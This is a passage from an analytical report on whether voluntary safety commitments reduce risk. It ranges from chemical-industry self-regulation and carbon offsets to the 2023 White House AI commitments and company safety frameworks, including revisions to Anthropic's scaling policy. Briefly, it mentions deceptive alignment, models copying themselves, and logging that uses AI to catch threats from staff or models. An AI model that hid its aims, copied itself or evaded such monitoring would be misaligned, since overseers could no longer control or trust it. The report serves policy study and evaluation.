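Regulators may also have scrutinized members less. In *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, Li and Khanna (2018) studied inspections by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US regulator of workplace safety. They focused on planned inspections, the only type not triggered by a plant's current performance. Members received fewer of these than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones, although their overall chance of an inspection was no lower. In a 2016 draft, they say they accounted for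 the possibility that inspections led companies to join.

This is the most direct evidence from the chemical industry that a voluntary commitment can displace a mandatory protection, but it doesn't prove that anyone was less safe as a result. If members really had fewer accidents, inspectors may have been right to spend their time elsewhere.

### What outside certification added

The trade association later accepted that self-assessment was not credible enough. From 2005 it required every member to pass an audit by an independent firm.

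*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' emissions before and after the change to third-party certification with those of other chemical plants. It covered 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) applied a similar test to accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect.

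The most likely reason is that certification doesn't require a company to reach any particular level of emissions. As Vidovic and colleagues explain in a 2013 draft, it confirms that the company has a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals. A heavily polluting plant could therefore pass if it had such a system.

These two studies isolate what certification added to the programme. They do not settle whether membership itself still slowed companies down after 2005.

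### Do companies that buy carbon credits cut less?

A company can buy carbon credits instead of cutting its own emissions. *Carbon Offsets* (Kim, Li and Wu, 2026) describes offsetting as a way for firms to reconcile their long-term climate promises with near-term viability, at a time when their direct cuts have fallen short. If credits cost less than direct cuts, a company has a reason to buy them and postpone its own reductions.

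The carbon credit industry says that companies that buy credits cut their own emissions faster than those that don't. Sylvera, which rates carbon credits, reported in *Carbon Credits: Permission to Pollute, or Pivotal for Progress?* (2023) that buyers were reducing emissions from their operations and purchased energy by 6.2% a year, compared with 3.4% for non-buyers. Sylvera has a commercial interest in a healthy market for credits, but the more serious problem is that the comparison cannot show whether buying credits caused the difference.

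*The negligible role of carbon offsetting in corporate climate strategies* (Stolz and Probst, 2025) examined 89 multinational companies, using their reported emissions and more than 400 sustainability reports. It found no significant difference between the climate strategies of companies that bought carbon credits and those that did not. The sample is small, but its companies used a quarter of all credits retired in 2022.

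Selection could hide an effect in either direction. A company with a committed chief executive and demanding shareholders may buy credits and also cut its emissions quickly, which makes the credits look better than they are if it would have cut just as quickly without them. An airline may buy credits because it has no affordable way to stop burning kerosene. Its emissions would have fallen slowly anyway, so the credits look worse than they are. A group of buyers that includes both kinds of company could cut emissions at the same average rate as non-buyers, even if credits had slowed some of them down.

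Whether buying credits slows a company's emissions cuts depends on how fast the same company would have cut if it had been unable to buy them. To estimate that, researchers would need something that pushed some companies into buying credits for reasons unrelated to their climate plans, as the New Jersey plant did for Dow. Without that, we can't conclude from Sylvera's figures that credits speed up cuts, or from Stolz and Probst's result that credits are harmless, although their result does make a large and general slowdown less likely.

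### Moral licensing

One way commitments could displace real reductions is through moral licensing, in which a good act makes a later bad one feel permitted. In an experiment reported in *Do Green Products Make Us Better People?* (Mazar and Zhong, 2010), students who had shopped in an online store full of environmentally friendly products were more likely to cheat and steal in a later task than students who had shopped in a conventional one.

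The evidence for moral licensing is weaker than it once looked. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations, which psychologists would call small to medium. But journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect. *Has the Evidence for Moral Licensing Been Inflated by Publication Bias?* (Kuper and Bott, 2019) corrected for this with two methods, one of which reduced the average to 0.18 and the other to about zero.

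Moral licensing has also been hard to replicate. Urban, Bahník and Kohlová (2019), in *Green consumption does not make people cheat*, failed in three attempts to reproduce the link between green shopping and cheating. However, Rotella and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, combined 111 experiments and found a larger licensing effect when other people had seen the original good act. AI companies announce most of their safety commitments publicly, so this larger effect could apply to them.

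In an AI company, moral licensing might mean that an executive who has announced a large grant for safety research finds it easier to approve a release before testing is finished. This is an inference from experiments on individuals, mostly with trivial stakes. A release decision usually involves several people, some of whom had nothing to do with the grant. Licensing is probably the weakest of the three explanations considered here, and displacement could easily occur without it.

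### Budget displacement

A commitment can also use up money or staff that would otherwise have reduced the same harm. Stolz and Probst report that the five largest buyers of carbon credits in their sample spent, on average, only 1% as much on offsetting as on capital investment. Many companies also passed the cost directly to their customers. Spending on this scale seems unlikely to deprive a serious programme of emissions cuts of the money it needs.

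But low spending on credits does not rule out displacement, because their low price makes them tempting. Suppose a company can eliminate a million tonnes of its own emissions for $100 million, or buy a million credits for $5 million. If it buys the credits and cancels the project, the credits have displaced a $100 million investment, even though the company spent only $5 million on them. The 1% figure is good evidence that credits do not crowd out other spending, but weak evidence that companies do not use them in place of cuts they are obliged to make.

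AI companies could be more limited by people and computing power than by money. For example, a company might promise to assign 100 researchers to a prominent safety project. If its total safety staff then grows by only 60, the other 40 have come from existing safety work, perhaps security or monitoring models already in use. The loss depends on what those 40 people were doing before. This too is inference, but outsiders could test it if the company published both the size of its pledge and the change in its total safety staff.

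Something similar may have happened in the chemical industry. A plant manager with a fixed budget who spends more on preventing explosions has less to spend on reducing routine leaks. That would fit the finding that members had fewer accidents and more pollution, but nobody has traced how the plants spent their budgets.

### Pre-emption of regulation

In the third mechanism, a voluntary measure keeps the government from passing a law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents the standard economic model of this process. Companies move first and decide how much to clean up. The public then decides whether to campaign for regulation, which takes resources because people have to organise, gather information and lobby. If the public campaigns, it and the companies compete to influence the law.

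Companies in the model therefore want to do just enough to make a campaign not worth the trouble. Let *L* be the value to the public of the law it would win, *K* the cost of winning it and *V* the value of the voluntary measure. The public stays at home if

*V* ≥ *L* − *K*

Suppose that the law is worth 10 and a campaign costs 3. A voluntary measure worth 7 is then enough to prevent the campaign.

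| | Protection | Campaign cost | Net benefit to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public campaigns and wins the law | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Voluntary measure worth 7 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Voluntary measure worth 4 that the public believes is worth 7 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

This simplified example shows how pre-emption can be harmless or even beneficial. When the public judges the voluntary measure correctly, it gets less protection than the law would have provided but avoids the cost of campaigning for that law. If companies offer slightly more than the minimum, the public is better off overall, and companies may also prefer the voluntary measure because it is cheaper. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett identify conditions under which self-regulation leaves nobody worse off once the costs of influencing policy are included. They also found that toxic releases fell faster in US states with higher conservation group membership,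 which suggests that companies were responding to a threat of regulation.

The accounting formula (*s* − *a*)*C* would count even the accurate pledge as a failure, because risk is 3 units higher than under the law. That is correct about risk, but it leaves out what it would have taken to pass the law and assumes the campaign would have succeeded. If the law had only a 50% chance of passing, its expected value would be 5, and a voluntary measure worth 7 would be a clear improvement.

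The harm comes from the case in the last row of the table, where the public loses 3 because it believed an exaggerated claim and gave up a campaign that would have been worthwhile.

If a law would prevent an AI catastrophe, *L* is very large compared with *K*, so the inequality implies that *V* would have to be almost as large as *L* to satisfy a well-informed public. A weak pledge could therefore pre-empt a strong law only if people overrated the pledge, the law had little chance of passing, or those who would benefit found it unusually hard to organise. This is an inference from the model, and all three conditions are plausible for AI. People might overrate a pledge, for example, because few voters can judge whether a test for dangerous capabilities is any good.

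Responsible Care is a poor example of an industry successfully pre-empting regulation. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite research by Givel, who drew on the trade association's confidential documents and described the programme as a publicity effort to stave off regulation. But Quality Digest reports that 87% of the programme went beyond US regulatory requirements in 1988, and only 25% did by 2002, because the law had caught up. The law might have caught up sooner without the programme, but nobody has measured any such delay.

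Regulators can also ease off without any change in the law, as Li and Khanna found with planned inspections. Economists disagree about whether this is a loss. *Voluntary Pollution Reductions* (Innes and Sam, 2008) cites a model by Maxwell and Decker in which the prospect of lighter enforcement persuades a company to invest in cleaner equipment. On this view, the regulator gives up some inspections in exchange for lower pollution. The argument depends on the company making the investment, and a regulator that eases enforcement for any company that signs a commitment gives up the inspections without securing the improvement. An AI regulator with few technical staff could make this mistake if it gave less scrutiny to any developer that had hired an auditor, whatever the auditor had examined.

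The nuclear industry is a more encouraging precedent. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US nuclear operators created their own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. King and Lenox report that the political scientist Joseph Rees judged it highly successful at reducing accident risk. It had few members, and they faced little economic competition. Most importantly, it was backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice revealed its own assessment of a plant to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

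King reaches a similar conclusion about self-regulation in general in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business. He writes that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members. If a commitment removes that threat, it is therefore also likely to weaken the companies' reason for keeping the commitment.

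## The 2023 White House commitments: what was delivered and what would have happened anyway

In 2023, American AI companies had reason to expect regulation. On 21 July, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments negotiated with the Biden administration. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) described them as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

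Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to 16.

Some of the promises were narrower than they sounded. The first seven companies' promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and everything else then on the market. For the September group, a model had to be more powerful than the company's own most advanced model.

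The commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable, according to *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press report that PBS carried on the day they were announced.

### How the companies scored

The most thorough check so far is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang and three colleagues. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's wording, and looked for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

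The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Publish each model's abilities, limits and test results | 64% |
| Research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy | 55% |
| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 53% |
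| Test models by red-teaming | 35% |
| Use AI on major problems such as cancer and climate change | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 17% or 23% |

Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who steals them can run the model. The study gives two averages for this commitment because it scores Palantir, which doesn't develop frontier models, in two ways. If Palantir counts as zero, the average is 17% and 11 companies score zero. The detailed results give Palantir full marks by default, which raises the average to 23% and leaves 10 companies at zero.

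Default passes also account for much of the 92% score for marking AI-generated content. Half of the companies had no flagship model that produced audio or images, so they passed without doing anything. Without these default passes and Palantir's, the overall average would fall from 53% to about 50%.

Red-teaming shows how the scoring works in practice. It means attacking a model on purpose to find out whether it will misbehave or help with something dangerous. Wang and colleagues turned this commitment into three indicators:

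- Internal testing. A company's own staff had to test for misuse, risks to society and threats to national security. Seven companies showed that they did.
- External testing. Outside experts had to take part in an organised exercise. Eight companies qualified.
- Coverage. The tests had to address every danger on the White House's list, from biological weapons to a model's ability to copy itself. Only OpenAI and Anthropic qualified.

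That makes 17 of 48 possible points, or 35%. Salesforce reported 19 internal exercises and two external ones but scored zero because it didn't give enough detail about what they covered or how it ran them. Cohere earned a point for taking part in a public event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. Each score is defensible under the criteria, but the 35% is a poor measure of how much testing the companies did.

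### Delivery that the scores miss, and credit they give too easily

Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept a promise and still scored zero. This matters most for the security of model weights, because a detailed public account of a company's security could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this but point out that at least one company had disclosed enough to satisfy each of the three security indicators, so the others could probably disclose more.

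The exception is the commitment on public reporting, which a company breaks by not publishing. All 16 companies described what their models could do, but only five reported safety evaluations for severe risks such as biological weapons or harm to children. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told MLex that companies had kept their promise to publish a report with each major new system. This is consistent with the scores, because a company can publish a report that leaves out the most important tests.

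The scoring is lenient in other places. The team gave credit for constructive steps even when a company also did something that worked against them. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children by partnering with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

In July 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety practices, gave a similar assessment in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. He thought most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. He also said Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, which the commitments specifically mention. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking ability, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

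### A bug bounty that came before the promise

The 53% measures how companies were behaving at the end of 2024, whatever the reason. It is not comparable to the achievement ratios for carbon credits, because Wang and colleagues did not subtract a baseline as Probst and colleagues did for each carbon project. Wang and colleagues recognise this gap and recommend that companies disclose whether the commitments changed what they did.

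OpenAI (2023) announced its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, on 11 April 2023, more than three months before the White House commitments. OpenAI still received both available points for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. The commitments can't have caused OpenAI to start the scheme, although they might have given the company a reason to keep or expand it.

The scheme may also not have satisfied the promise. Wang and colleagues credited OpenAI with expanding it to cover problems with its models. But when the scheme launched, TechTarget reported that it excluded the content of models' responses, and Stein-Perlman said in 2024 that it still excluded problems with the models themselves. He added that the White House wording was so vague that a bounty with large exclusions arguably complied.

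OpenAI later started a separate scheme for safety flaws. According to OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty*, the scheme excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), but the company occasionally runs private programmes for particular dangers, such as biological risks. This is a better candidate for a real improvement. However, the document refers to GPT-5, which came out two years after the commitments, and much else had changed by then.

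Commentators suspected from the start that the commitments changed little. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, a 2023 news item from DeepLearning.AI, an education company, suggested that companies might already be following most of them. The scores fit that suspicion. Every company described its models' abilities, which also helps to sell them, while far fewer published test results for severe risks, which could put customers off.

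### Did the best companies sign first?

The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Members averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

Adverse selection would produce this result, because companies that already had safety teams and testing programmes would have scored well even if the forum had never met. But a real effect of membership could also explain it, since the forum publishes technical guidance and its members may have improved by learning from one another.

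Part of the gap between members and non-members comes from how companies were scored. Membership earned companies a point for sharing information with competitors and usually another for belonging to a body that shares information about risks. Only a few non-members earned either point by other means. These two indicators account for about five percentage points of the 34-point gap.

Companies that signed the commitments in July 2023 also scored higher than those that signed in September, averaging 69% compared with 45%. The two extra months can't explain much of the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments better fit the first group's business practices. Inflection, the only July signer outside the forum, scored 37%, but one company is too few to separate the effect of signing early from the effect of joining the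 forum.

### A comparison that could separate cause from selection

Separating the effect of signing from selection would take scores for both signers and non-signers, before and after July 2023. Let *S*₀ and *S*₁ be the signers' average scores before and after, and *N*₀ and *N*₁ the non-signers'. The estimated effect of signing is then

(*S*₁ − *S*₀) − (*N*₁ − *N*₀)

Suppose signers rose from 40% to 70% and non-signers from 20% to 35%. Signers improved by 30 points and non-signers by 15, so the estimated effect of signing is 15 points. Crediting the commitments with the full 70% would overstate their effect almost fivefold. Researchers could replace these invented numbers with real ones by applying Wang and colleagues' 30 indicators to archived company documents.

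It is hard to find companies that made no such promise to compare with the signers. Seven companies that had not signed at the White House, including Mistral, xAI and Zhipu, made similar commitments at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. The cleanest comparison therefore covers only the ten months between the two events. Even then, it could understate the commitments' effect if non-signers copied what signers were doing, or overstate it if signers were already improving faster before July 2023.

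A similar test is possible for the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon and Meta joined ten months after the founders, so a researcher could check whether Microsoft's and Google's practices improved faster than theirs during those ten months, and whether Amazon's and Meta's practices improved after they joined.

The closest published figures are for transparency. Control Plane Labs' *They asked for regulation*, a blog post, reports results from a Stanford index that scores AI developers on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 to 41 in a year. Meta, which signed the White House commitments, fell by 29 points, and Mistral, which did not, fell by 37. Two companies are too few to attribute the eight-point difference to signing, and Mistral had made the Seoul commitments.

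### One promise in three documents

The companies' promise to let outsiders red-team their models appears in three sets of commitments made within a year. The White House commitments came first, followed by a voluntary code of conduct from the G7, a group of seven large democracies, in October 2023 and the Seoul commitments in May 2024.

| Document | Outside testing | What it added |
|---|---|---|
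| White House, July 2023 | Red-teaming with independent experts for major releases | |
| G7 code, October 2023 | Independent external tests, such as red-teaming, at several stages | More risks to test for, and a plan for monitoring |
| Seoul, May 2024 | External red-teaming for severe and novel threats | Seven new companies, and published safety frameworks |

Later commitments barely change the White House wording. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* repeats much of the White House's list of dangers, including models that can "self-replicate" and systems that lower "barriers to entry" for weapons development. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the Seoul text, restates all eight White House commitments in their original order in a single paragraph and describes them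 as current best practices.

Nine of the 16 companies first listed at Seoul had made the White House commitments. The two lists add up to 32 promises of outside red-teaming from only 23 companies. A company that hired one outside team to test one model could report that work under both sets of commitments and under the G7 code.

In 2024, 27 technology companies signed an accord to protect elections from AI-generated deception. The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reviewed what the companies had done. The Brennan Center also published Amazon's reply, which cited red-teaming done in line with the company's earlier voluntary commitments on AI. Amazon was open about this, so it was not deceiving anyone, but a reader who credited the election accord with that testing would be counting it twice.

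This exaggeration does harm only if people act on it. For example, a minister who believes that each of three agreements led to new improvements may see less need for a binding fourth measure.

The repetition was also deliberate. In July 2023 the administration said it wanted its commitments to support the G7's work and a forthcoming British summit on AI safety, according to the fact sheet that AGORA archived as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* praised the G7 code for extending the White House promises beyond the United States. A promise that Google has already made is still new when xAI or Mistral makes it, and it might change what that company does.

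Anthropic has published a page that lists every commitment it has made and matches overlapping ones to the same actions, which avoids most of the confusion. If every signer did this, outsiders could count each company's actions instead of its promises.

### Where the companies stand in 2026

In the most recent broad scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts graded nine companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. Meta came fourth. These four all belong to the White House group (DeepMind is part of Google), but the five companies ranked below them, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, do not.

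That ranking is weaker evidence that the White House commitments worked than it seems, because companies that had made nearly the same promise got very different grades. xAI, Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu) all promised outside red-teaming at Seoul. On risk assessment, the part of the index closest to that promise, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+, Meta a D+ and each of the other five companies a D- or an F. Differences in money, staff and the founders' interest in safety probably explain more of the ranking than signing does. The grades can't prove this, since the weaker companies might have done even less without the Seoul commitments.

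Companies have also moved up and down the rankings without making or withdrawing any of these government-brokered promises. In the latest edition, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

The institute campaigns for stricter regulation of AI, and the grades are expert judgements, so the rankings are probably more reliable than the low marks. The index concludes that at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, leaders' reassuring public messages don't match the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. It calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". It also reports that all four leading companies have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. Those pledges were part of the companies' own safety frameworks, not the White House commitments.

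### Something for outsiders to check

Several people told Transformer that the commitments were a good first step, because companies could act on them faster than Congress could pass a law, and because policymakers could see early versions of possible rules at work. Shannon Kellogg, a vice president at Amazon, said the commitments had become a foundation for the company's work with governments around the world. Amazon has an interest in saying so, but the G7 and Seoul texts support his claim.

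The commitments also gave outsiders a standard that the companies had accepted. MLex asked the seven original signers what they had done, and all except Inflection gave details. Wang and colleagues could hold companies to their own promises rather than to a standard the researchers had invented. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, could also treat a broken public promise as deceptive.

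If a researcher finds a gap and the company closes it to avoid embarrassment, the commitment has reduced risk, although less directly than its text suggests. A carbon-style calculation could easily miss this benefit. Outside scrutiny also seems to draw out information. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies answered the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time that year.

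But outsiders can grade a company without a promise from it. The institute uses its own indicators, and it grades DeepSeek, which made neither the White House nor the original Seoul commitments. A promise also lets critics accuse a company of breaking its word, but that is hard to prove when the wording is as loose as "empowering trust and safety teams". The G7 has gone further than the White House. It asked the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, to develop ways of monitoring the G7's code, as the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) explains.

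### Did the promises delay regulation?

Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company appear to be taking significant action when it has changed nothing. If officials believed this appearance, they might regulate less.

The timing suggests that the voluntary commitments did not displace binding rules in 2023. President Biden issued an executive order with binding requirements for AI companies that October, three months after the first companies signed. His administration would have had little reason to do so if it thought the commitments had solved the problem. The next administration rescinded the order but did not cancel the commitments. This alone is not evidence of displacement, because the new administration might have rescinded the order even if the companies had promised nothing.

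The commitments' effect on Congress is harder to assess. When Transformer reviewed them in July 2024, no binding US rule yet required companies to keep them. The commitments may have made legislators feel less urgency, or legislators may have been unable to agree on a law anyway. Evidence that a bill's sponsor dropped a testing requirement because of the commitments would support the first explanation.

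## Company safety frameworks: promises that can be rewritten

A developer's safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The developer can rewrite this document, whereas the White House commitments have kept the same wording since 2023. Anthropic has published nine versions of its framework since September 2023.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea that year. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such a policy.

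### How a framework works

A typical framework has four parts. The examples here come mostly from the version Anthropic now uses, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

- The capability threshold describes what a dangerous model could do. One of Anthropic's thresholds is a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage.
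- The test is how the company finds out whether a model has crossed the threshold. Testers have to draw out the model's full ability, because a poor prompt can make a capable model look harmless.
- The safeguard is the protection the company should have in place once a model crosses. For weapons, it includes classifiers (separate AI systems that screen requests and answers) and controls against theft of the model's weights.
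- The consequence is what the company does if the safeguard isn't ready. In its 2023 version, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research centre on AI governance.

Even a forest project that isn't permanent does some good, because the trees store carbon while they stand. A promise to pause, however, does most of its good when a model crosses a threshold and the safeguard is missing. Until then, the company gives up little by keeping the promise.

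Suppose a company claims that its framework removes 100 units of risk, 30 by making the company build safeguards early and 70 by making it hold back an unsafe model. If the company builds the safeguards but withdraws the promise to hold back a model before having to act on it, the achievement ratio *a* is at most 0.3. The numbers are invented, but the timing of a revision matters more than how long the promise lasted.

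### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic publishes a log of its changes. The main ones are these:

| Version | Tightened | Loosened |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Routine tests every six months instead of three; a threshold for self-copying now prompts only further tests and preparation |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
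| 2.2, May 2025 | | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Regular risk reports and public safety goals | No more promise to hold back unsafe models whatever rivals do |
| 3.2, April 2026 | A trust that helps choose the board can demand outside reviews | |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose every redaction in a risk report | Fewer staff are guaranteed the full report; narrower threshold for AI research |

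Version 3.0 made the most important change. In version 2.0, Anthropic still described its central commitment as not training or deploying models without adequate safeguards. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It calls its new safety goals public targets rather than hard commitments. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

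Several rules changed shortly before they would have applied. Anthropic narrowed its security standard on 14 May 2025 and activated that standard for a new model eight days later. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating research, and two weeks later it replaced the policy containing that threshold.

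This timing fits the suspicion that Anthropic drops rules when they start to constrain it, but it also fits the more innocent explanation that people find a rule's faults when they first have to apply it. The February case is mixed, because Anthropic published a sabotage risk report for its new model on the same day, even though it had decided that the model did not cross the threshold.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

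OpenAI has revised its framework less often. The first version (OpenAI, 2023) graded models from low to critical risk and allowed release only if the grade was medium or below after safeguards. *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (OpenAI, 2025) replaced this scale with two capability levels. A model with "high" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "critical" capability also needs them during development.

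The new version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives much more attention to misaligned models inside the company. The independent review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes this change. But it objects that OpenAI does not specify how sure it must be that safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that OpenAI also stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk.

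The framework has led OpenAI to warn the public promptly at least once. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in a forthcoming model called Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. Such disclosure has some value even if the company later weakens the rule behind it, because governments and other companies can prepare.

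Google DeepMind has mostly added to its framework. The first version (Google DeepMind, 2024) covered autonomy, biological weapons, hacking and AI research. Version 2.0 (Google DeepMind, 2025) added deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims, but removed the separate category for autonomy. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (Google DeepMind, 2025) added harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI dropped a similar category.

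Revisions can also strengthen a framework. Under the current version of its framework, from April 2026, Google DeepMind starts assessing and reducing some risks before a model reaches the critical level. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, adds that the company raised its security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-funded criminal or other non-state groups.

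### What happens when a rival is less careful

All three companies' frameworks include provisions about competitors. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the rival. The last condition limits how far OpenAI can lower its requirements, but that limit can be very low if the rival is careless.

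In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's framework also allowed the company to relax its commitments if rivals relaxed theirs. Version 3 instead applies its strict promise only if rivals are far behind or well protected. The promise covers "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research.

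| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model is well protected | To match or exceed their protection, and delay until it does |
| A close rival has weak protection | No promise to delay, although it "would strongly consider" pausing |

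The last row, probably the most dangerous situation, is the only one with no firm promise. Anthropic also judges for itself which row applies.

A carbon registry would not accept a forest project whose owner could start logging whenever a neighbour did. The argument for such an exception is stronger in AI, because Anthropic's pause may prevent nothing if a rival's unsafe model causes a catastrophe, while a forest still stores carbon after a neighbour logs. Anthropic also argues that careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research during a pause.

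### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

Anthropic's most demanding threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research, because models could then improve faster than people can understand or control them. A company meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI doubles the pace of progress.

Anthropic illustrates the doubling with an example. Suppose computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally grow threefold in a year. Together they give a ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, which gives

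9 × 9 = 81

If the normal yearly multiple is *g*, the threshold is *g*². Anthropic must use the higher of two baselines: the pace it would expect without much help from AI, or the fastest pace it has sustained without such help. Automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

Under the July 2026 revision, AI can double the pace of progress compared with what would have happened without it and still not meet Anthropic's threshold. Suppose progress would have slowed from ninefold to threefold a year without AI, but AI's help keeps it at ninefold. The pace is then double what it would have been, because ninefold progress is two threefold increases a year instead of one. Anthropic would not count the threshold as met, because progress is no faster than before and such a trend might simply continue rather than take off.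 This is a sensible definition of a runaway process, but it also lets AI do a great deal of the research without meeting the threshold.

Anthropic used its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public, to announce that it had met the threshold. On 2 November it warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic amended the filing on 10 November to say it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models". A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. METR, which saw an unredacted risk report, thought it plausible that Anthropic had already met the threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking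 it had not.

At this threshold, Anthropic's policy commits it to:

- explore unconventional ways to protect its systems from the world's best-resourced attackers
- log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats from staff or models
- test its models systematically for misalignment
- become better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders in its bug bounty programmes
- publish risk reports on all of this, with outside review

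None of these steps requires Anthropic to stop. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force until February, called for, at minimum, security that could resist theft by states once models reached a similar threshold. Anthropic now recommends roughly that level of security to the industry, while its own plan is to research how to achieve something like it.

Some of the required work was also under way before November. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April. It met the goal on jailbreaks on 6 October, at least for its biological weapons classifiers, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The November announcement cannot have caused either step, although the framework itself may have.

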